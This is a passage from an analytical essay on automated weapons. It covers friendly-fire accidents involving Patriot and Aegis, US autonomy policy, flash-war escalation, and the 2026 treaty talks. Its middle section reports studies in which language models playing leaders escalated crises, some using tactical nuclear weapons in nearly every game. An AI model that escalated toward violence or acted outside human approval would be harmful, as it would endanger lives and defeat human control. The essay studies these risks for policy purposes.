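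The F/A-18 shooting fits this account well, since a safeguard contributed to the accident. But the paper's main evidence that accidents are inevitable comes from nuclear plants, space shuttles and an oil rig. The Patriot record can't show whether they are, because the Army had left known faults uncorrected. Accidents in a force that had fixed the faults it knew about would be better evidence.

The second explanation is organisational discipline. Hawley names nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers among the organisations that run dangerous technology reliably, and says that the Army's Patriot units don't belong on the list. If discipline explains the difference, the Navy's Aegis ships should do better than Patriot, but the *Vincennes*, an Aegis ship, complicates that prediction. Its crew had little experience of using Aegis under pressure, and *Newsweek* reported that one senior officer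 used his screen to hold sticky notes. Discipline could matter and this crew lacked it, or a good naval tradition may not extend to every ship. A fair comparison of Aegis with Patriot would count the ambiguous aircraft each had to classify as well as the friendly or civilian aircraft each shot down.

*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces such accidents to how armed forces bought the software years earlier. Under the usual "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements at the start, a contractor builds the system, and its users try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. Hawley makes the same complaint about Patriot.

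In Ding's clearest example, a Patriot battery failed in the opposite way. In February 1991 it did not intercept a Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The software's timing became less accurate the longer the computer ran. If a clock is a third of a second out and the incoming missile travels 1,700 metres a second, the radar will look for it nearly 600 metres from its true position. Specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. Better contact with the crews would have corrected that assumption.

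This explains well why known faults survive, but it is less convincing as a general explanation of accidents, because Ding started from three well-known accidents and traced each one back to the waterfall method. If armed forces bought most of their software that way, the method also produced systems that worked safely. His contrasting case is the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift. Air Force developers worked closely with its users, and when the system struggled with the number of flights, they made several fixes within twelve hours. But users of scheduling software could report trouble at any time, whereas an air defence crew may go years without firing and then have one minute to act.

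The three explanations overlap. Procurement best explains why the Dhahran fault and the poor identification system were still there, and Perrow's theory best explains how the F/A-18 accident unfolded. Discipline is the hardest to judge. Ding doubts that experienced operators could have greatly reduced the risk, because they would have had little time and information. He seems too pessimistic, since the British inquiry found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado. Waiting is dangerous, however, if the missile is real.

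### Who could have foreseen them

| Accident | Who had some warning | Was it emergent? |
|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes*, 1988 | Jaffe, who had asked for a climb indicator | Yes, if the reassigned track number misled the crew |
| Dhahran, 1991 | The specialists who had written a correction | No, it was a software fault |
| Tornado, 2003 | Testers, who had seen the software take aircraft for anti-radiation missiles | Partly, since a transponder failed but the software and crew followed their rules |
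| F/A-18, 2003 | Hawley, for the general kind of error | Yes, mostly |

In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on Patriot's automatic mode. By his own account, an officer who worked on the Army's investigation later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". That is probably too generous, since a general warning about automation could hardly have included the ghost track or the standby order. Hawley himself claims only that specialists like him can predict the kinds of error very well, but not how many there will be or when. This corresponds to the distinction between susceptibility and timing used for markets and power grids.

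Hawley also calls the Patriot shootings normal accidents. This is consistent with having predicted them, since Perrow made much the same distinction between what people can and can't foresee.

None of these accidents had a sustaining loop. The damage was done within minutes and led to no further shots. The F-16 incident came closer to having one. Two days after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to the F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired a missile at it. Each side was responding to an apparent threat from the other, but no one was hurt and the incident ended there.

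In December 2024 the American cruiser *Gettysburg*, which also carries Aegis, mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators survived. We can't tell from the presence of Aegis alone whether software misclassified the aircraft, as happened with the Tornado, or the ship's crew misread good data, as on the *Vincennes*. Determining the part automation played in a friendly-fire shooting requires records of the firing mode, what the screens showed and who gave the order.

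### What American policy requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012. Its stated aim, as quoted by the research group FAS, is to minimise failures "that could lead to unintended engagements". The causes it lists include human error, faulty code, lost communications and enemy cyberattacks. According to AGORA's summary, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the January 2023 version requires testing and evaluation, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Breaking Defense reports that this version added a flowchart for approvals and a working group, but no major new limits.

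Patriot would have met many of these requirements in 2003. Tests had already shown that it could confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, but testing only helps if someone has to fix the faults it finds. The crews could also abort a missile in flight, which is only useful when the operator can tell that something is wrong. Hawley reports that a similar requirement for "positive human control" had little effect on air defences for about twenty years. Officials considered it met as long as someone was sitting at the console.

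Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons can operate fully autonomously and that only doctrine and policy keep them semi-autonomous. The early instruction not to use Patriot's automatic mode was one such restriction, and it lasted until the mode became useful in a war.

On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was still pending in late July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. In a June letter to the defense secretary, US senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid revision could shorten testing or limit commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. A Senate panel approved its own rules that summer, according to the Arms Control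 Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Other Pentagon plans point towards more automation. Targeting doctrine approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action while a human monitors it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that by December the department was setting deadlines for the new command. If the doctrine is put into practice, more operators will have to notice within seconds when a system they have learned to trust is wrong, as Patriot crews had to in 2003.

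## Opposing automated weapons and unintended escalation

The Patriot and *Vincennes* accidents ended quickly, partly because the aircraft under attack had no automated weapons to fire back. When two opposing forces both have such weapons, each side's shots can prompt the other to shoot. A flash war is a hypothesised rapid escalation of this kind, and nobody has recorded one. Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* used the phrase in 2015, by analogy with the flash crash.

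### How a flash war would work

Defense One's simplest example comes from bookselling. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price a textbook about flies. The first program charged 1.27059 times the second's price, and the second charged 0.9983 times the first's, so each round of changes multiplied both prices by about 1.27. From a starting price of $100, about 52 rounds would take the book to $23.6 million, the price it reached that April. The second program only ever undercut its competitor slightly, so its owner could have studied its rule at length without seeing any danger.

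Suppose two countries keep armed drones on either side of a disputed strait. Country A's drones fire 1.5 shots for every shot they detect, and country B's fire 0.8. The product of these rates is 1.2, so each exchange is 20% larger than the one before. A malfunction makes A's drones fire ten shots. B returns 8, A returns 12, and after ten exchanges A is firing about 62 shots at a time. If A's drones instead fired one shot for every shot they detected, the product would be 0.8, and the shooting would die out after A had fired about 50 shots in total and B about 40. Neither government can work out in advance whether the shooting will grow or die out, because each knows only the rate at which its own drones return fire.

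Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives reasons to expect this ignorance to last. He was then a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. His argument has three steps:

- Opposing forces hide the rules their weapons follow, because an enemy who can predict a weapon can exploit it. Neither side can therefore test how the two sets of rules interact.
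- The harm a weapon can do before someone corrects it depends on how dangerous its task is and how long the correction takes. The faster machines react to each other, the more happens during that time.
- A stock market has regulators who can impose a circuit breaker. In war, Scharre writes, there is "no arbiter to call 'time out'".

He made the same comparison between markets and battlefields in Foreign Policy (2018).

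Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, apply the argument to a crisis in which two opposing drone swarms are close together but no fighting has started. A swarm that waits to confirm an attack may not survive it, so each swarm's software has to react within a split second, perhaps by counter-attacking. Sunlight glinting off metal, a sudden movement or a malfunction could then set off both swarms. During the Cold War, officers who received a false missile warning usually had 10 to 30 minutes to check it, and Altmann and Sauer argue that automated weapons would remove this time.

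Both researchers belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and want a ban, but they say the mechanism doesn't apply when only one side has automated weapons.

The argument about unintended escalation is stronger for the first few minutes of fighting than for what follows. Two swarms could destroy each other without anyone deciding they should, but governments usually have to make further decisions before that becomes a war. The automated exchange matters most if it kills many people or damages something a government cannot do without, such as the sensors that warn it of a nuclear attack.

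### Replies to the argument

Weapons are much slower than trades. A program can sell shares again within thousandths of a second, but a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes three minutes to cross five kilometres. If country A has 200 shots, it runs out after about nine exchanges. These take nearly an hour with such drones, which is long enough for a telephone call, but only a minute and a half with missiles that cross the strait in five seconds. So this reply works much better for slow weapons than for fast ones.

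It hardly works for cyberattacks, which have no distance to cover. In Defense One's example, country B's defences trace an intrusion to country A and attack the computers it came from. A's defences then do the same to B. As the attacks multiply, they pass preset thresholds that allow retaliation against more networks.

Forces are also spread out, and only weapons that can detect an exchange of fire can join it, so a clash between two patrols may not draw in other forces. Altmann and Sauer's case depends on swarms operating at close range. But militaries also want their weapons to share what they detect, which would let a distant unit react to a shot it could not have detected itself.

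Another reply is that uncrewed weapons can wait longer before firing. A pilot under fire may have to shoot back to survive, whereas a government can programme a drone to hold fire even if it gets hit. That would lower A's number in the strait example. But CNA's *Summary Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* points out that the lack of risk to personnel can also make leaders more willing to escalate on purpose.

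Commanders have their own reasons to keep control, since a weapon that fires without permission may hit friendly forces or start an unintended war. Scharre thinks that people could approve each target in many situations with little delay, and he doubts that fully autonomous offensive weapons are necessary. But competition makes that control harder to keep. Altmann and Sauer quote Bob Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States might face a rival "more willing to delegate authority to machines" and would have to decide how to respond.

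The lack of any recorded flash war is so far only weak evidence against the argument that opposing automated weapons could start one. Activists say that drones that choose their own targets have struck in a few conflict zones, but there has been no widespread rollout, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV in November 2026. Two large forces of such weapons have therefore had few chances to meet. Several years of close contact between them without a runaway exchange would be much stronger evidence.

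Some researchers think that deliberate war deserves more attention than accidents. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that most writing on military AI focuses on risks and ethics and neglects how the technology affects bargaining between states. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, models two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. In the model, automated weapons can make war more likely by improving an attacker's chances, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising its political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. This doesn't contradict the flash war argument, but a common halt wouldn't help prevent a deliberate war.

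### RAND's wargame with automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), published by the American research organisation RAND, describes a wargame that is the closest thing to a test of the argument. Human players commanded forces that included automated systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The systems' speed led to escalation that the players had not intended.

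Some players also changed the autonomy settings to show the other side how determined they were. This weakens the reply that commanders want control. A leader who switches weapons to automatic makes a threat harder to withdraw, and may do it for that reason. If both sides signal this way, they remove the human check at the most dangerous point in the crisis. RAND adds that machines will probably be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

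One exploratory game can show that a sequence of events is plausible, but not how often it would occur. The game's designers also decide how quickly its machines react and what triggers them, and the flash war argument is largely about those two things.

### Language models in simulated crises

Most of the newer experiments use language models as players. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of invented countries. According to Stanford HAI, all five showed some escalation, in patterns that were hard to predict. The most erratic model was the only one not trained on human feedback. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes, however, that peaceful actions were more common than escalation and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

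*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. In the scenario, an American weapon with an automatic firing mode misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models and the experts agreed to a considerable extent, but the models could be more aggressive, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed. These models are now well out of date, and the study matters mainly because later researchers built on it.

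In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which didn't have to match their action. Occasionally, the game replaced a player's choice with a more severe one and told only that player it was an accident.

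At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Nuclear moves made the opponent back off only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, twice because of the accident rule, after GPT-5.2 had chosen a drastic step short of all-out war. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in every game with a deadline but in only 17% of its games without one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so he can't fully separate the two effects.

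A rate of 95% per game could result from a much lower rate per choice. An average game had nearly 16 turns, or about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, 96% of games would include at least one. The choices weren't independent, but the calculation shows how a small chance of a strike at each choice can make one nearly certain over a long crisis.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested single decisions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They asked eight models questions based on 151 scenarios, repeating each question five times and collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, nearly all of them threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers. At that rate, about 45% of games with 31 choices would include a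 strike, less than half the share Payne found.

The same study found that models answered inconsistently, which is a reason to distrust any single figure. Each model received the same question five times, with the options in a random order, and gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the escalation prompts. The language of the question can also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models a fixed history of nine rounds of rising conflict and asked only for the tenth decision, so that only the language varied. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

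*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts League and Dawson (2026), is the most direct challenge to Payne. They put two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute into a simulated crisis and let language models set their own goals and describe their own moves. The models avoided war, and did so again when one side had additional tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers gave that side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms.

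League and Dawson suspect that the objectives written into a game produce much of the escalation that others attribute to the models. However, they ran each version only a few times, and their game differed from Payne's in both the goals and the way players made moves, so they can't tell which difference mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying those two features separately. The experiment would be cheap, and until someone runs it, Payne's 95% is best read as applying only to the models and game he tested.

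### Why these results say little about fielded weapons

The language models in these experiments play a president or an adviser choosing a national strategy. The software in an air defence battery or a drone has a much narrower task, such as deciding whether an object is a missile and whether to fire at it. We can infer almost nothing about how that software would classify a radar track from a language model's threat of nuclear war in a written exercise.

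The games also leave out most of what determines whether a fast loop can sustain itself, including sensor misidentification, flight times and limited ammunition. Payne describes his scenarios as "deliberately artificial" and says that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His accident rule is the most relevant feature because it reproduces a real problem, that the other side sees an action but not whether anyone intended it. But the designer chose the probability of an accident, and we don't know the real rates.

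No one can check the results against reality either, because there has never been a nuclear exchange between two nuclear-armed powers. Human wargames have the same weakness. League and Dawson also found that France always invaded Russia in their Napoleonic games, whatever the state of the game, which suggests that models sometimes reproduce historical events when they appear to be reasoning about a crisis.

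The simulations are more relevant to advice than to weapons. If officials consult such models during a crisis, a tendency to recommend threats could matter, and so could answers that vary between runs. A better test for weapons would connect the actual control software of two forces in a simulator. Separate teams would set each side's rules and keep them secret, and researchers would count how many shots each shot provoked over thousands of runs. Allies could test their systems together this way, though enemies would not.

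### Which conditions carry over

In the systems examined earlier, five conditions made prediction or control easier. A sixth, the presence of opponents who gain by defeating warnings or halts, made it harder. The table shows how far each condition holds for weapons.

| Condition | Markets | Power grids | Cloud systems | One side's own weapons | Weapons facing an enemy's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
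| One operator or rule-maker | Mostly, for shares; no for crypto | Partly: shared rules, many owners | Yes, within one company | Yes, a single command | No |
| A safe stopping state | Usually | No, but operators can cut off some customers | Partly: the service can reject some requests | Only when no attack is coming | Only if both sides stop |
| Reversible losses | Partly: exchanges cancelled some trades in 2010 | Mostly: power returns, but some harm is permanent | Mostly | No | No, and deaths invite retaliation |
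| Shared data | Prices are public, but programs' rules are secret | Partly, and it failed in Ohio | Yes, in principle | Yes in principle, but poor in Iraq in 2003 | Very little, and some of it is deliberately false |
| Repeated trials | Many small crashes, few large ones | Many simulations, few large blackouts | Many outages and stress tests | Exercises, but little combat | Almost none |
| Opponents who gain by defeating warnings or halts | Some, such as spoofers | Rarely, apart from saboteurs | Sometimes, such as hackers | Yes, once an enemy is present | Yes |

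One side's own weapons are most like a cloud service, because a single organisation sets the rules, can read its own records and can switch everything off. Stress tests and models of the whole system should therefore help an air defence force for the same reasons they help AWS, although the force can't learn from mistakes as freely when each one may kill someone. Commanders could have corrected much of what went wrong with Patriot in 2003 without Iraq's cooperation.

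Automated weapons facing an enemy's weapons have almost none of the conditions that make failures easier to predict and control, and the enemy gains by defeating warnings and halts. Halting both sides' weapons together depends on having one rule-maker and a safe stopping state. An early warning signal depends on data and repeated trials, and an enemy who knew about the signal would try to trigger it falsely or suppress it. Trading programs face a mild version of this problem in spoofing, which is illegal, whereas deceiving enemy sensors is a normal part of war.

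Either side can loosen the coupling beforehand on its own, so this requires none of the helpful conditions. In the strait example, country A can stop the exchange from growing by changing its rule from firing three shots for every two it receives to firing one for one. A doesn't need B's consent, but the change works only if B fires, on average, less than one shot for each one it receives.

The table also makes enemies look more opposed than they usually are. Two governments may disagree about almost everything and still both prefer to avoid a war that starts by mistake. Any substitute for a common halt has to rely on that preference.

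### Substitutes for a common halt

If a rule kept automated weapons 50 kilometres apart, the slow drones in the earlier example would take half an hour to cover the distance instead of three minutes. Distance gives much less protection against fast missiles. A time limit also helps, because a weapon that switches itself off after twenty minutes can't still be fighting an hour later. Both limits work like the safe spacing that air traffic control keeps between aircraft, and a country can impose them on its own weapons.

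Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement among the leading powers to restrict encounters between swarms and to keep automated weapons away from nuclear forces. They think such an agreement is unlikely because these states would have to give up too much military capability. The restriction on nuclear forces seems more achievable than they suggest, since each side's own nuclear forces would be safer in return.

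A hotline between governments can help only if the crisis lasts long enough for a call and each side trusts what the other says. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Soviet leaders could have telephoned Washington, but as Scharre points out, the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one.

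Whether a call could stop a fight already under way depends on what each side gains by continuing. Here are some invented losses for country A:

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 0 | 10 |
| A continues | 1 | 8 |

A should stop if it expects B to stop, since even a victory would mean a loss of 1, and continue if it expects B to continue. With these numbers, stopping is better once A thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that B will stop, so a believable message could end the fighting. But if A would gain 2 by continuing after B stopped, continuing would be better whatever B did, and a promise over the telephone would not change A's choice. Defense One assumes this second case when it describes two countries whose automated cyber defences are attacking each other. The first case seems more likely when neither side wanted the fight.

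Existing rules for ships and aircraft do not make clear how to treat uncrewed ones. In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation, and the United States called the seizure unlawful. The dispute did not lead to fighting, but CNA uses it to show that the thresholds are uncertain.

The Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution used a tabletop game to examine new safety rules for such craft. According to Breaking Defense, the expert players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then broke them. When two sides react to each other, restraint by one reduces the product of their reactions, so it lowers the risk even if the other side changes nothing. However, a rival who learns the rules can use them to push closer.

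**Human approval.** Scharre compares a person who authorises each shot to a circuit breaker, because the next shot can't follow automatically from the last. His example is C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells. It automatically tracks incoming fire and marks off the space around friendly aircraft, but an operator must approve each target. Approval slows an exchange and, if operators sometimes refuse, also reduces the number of shots that each shot provokes. Hawley's warning about Patriot crews applies here too, since operators who always approve add only a delay.

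Approval also needs a working radio link, which an enemy will try to jam. Scharre describes three ways to prepare a weapon for losing contact:

- A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved.
- A fail-dangerous weapon may also use limited, proportionate force to defend itself.
- A fail-deadly weapon can choose new targets.

An enemy that jams a fail-deadly weapon frees it to attack without supervision. Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous compromise may be justified. But if both sides adopt it and each answers one shot with one shot, the product of their reactions is exactly one, so the exchange doesn't grow but continues until one side runs out of ammunition. A slightly less than proportionate response would be safer for both.

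### The treaty talks of November 2026

An international agreement could commit both sides to some of these limits. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In November 2026, its review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Anews reports that the experts will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be legally binding.

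This was much less than many governments wanted. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had sought a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed starting negotiations. In October, 163 states in a General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, more than 95 countries supported a treaty at the conference. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

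The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. According to Anews, it wants a binding agreement that prohibits autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and restricts the rest. The United States and Russia opposed an immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, which WFTV's report attributes to their wish for more freedom to develop the weapons. Some governments also argue that existing humanitarian law, which applies to every weapon, is sufficient. Supporters of automated weapons can add that fast defences save lives when hundreds of missiles arrive together, and that a broad ban might remove those defences.

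Enforcement is another problem. Altmann and Sauer, who favour a ban, concede that a remotely controlled weapon and an automated one can look identical, and that a state could change the software within minutes of an inspection. They suggest that each weapon keep a tamper-proof record of its sensor data and the commands it received, which a state would hand over if others accused it of cheating. Such records could show afterwards whether a person had approved a strike, but they couldn't stop an exchange in progress.

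Even the Red Cross's proposal might not cover a flash war. The talks concentrate on humanitarian law, which mainly protects civilians and limits suffering, and a fight between two swarms at sea might harm no civilians. A ban on unpredictable weapons would also have to specify what counts as predictable. Each drone over the strait follows a simple rule, so its owner can predict its responses perfectly, just as each bookseller could predict its own prices. Testers would have to check what a weapon does when another automated weapon reacts to it, but they won't have the enemy's software.
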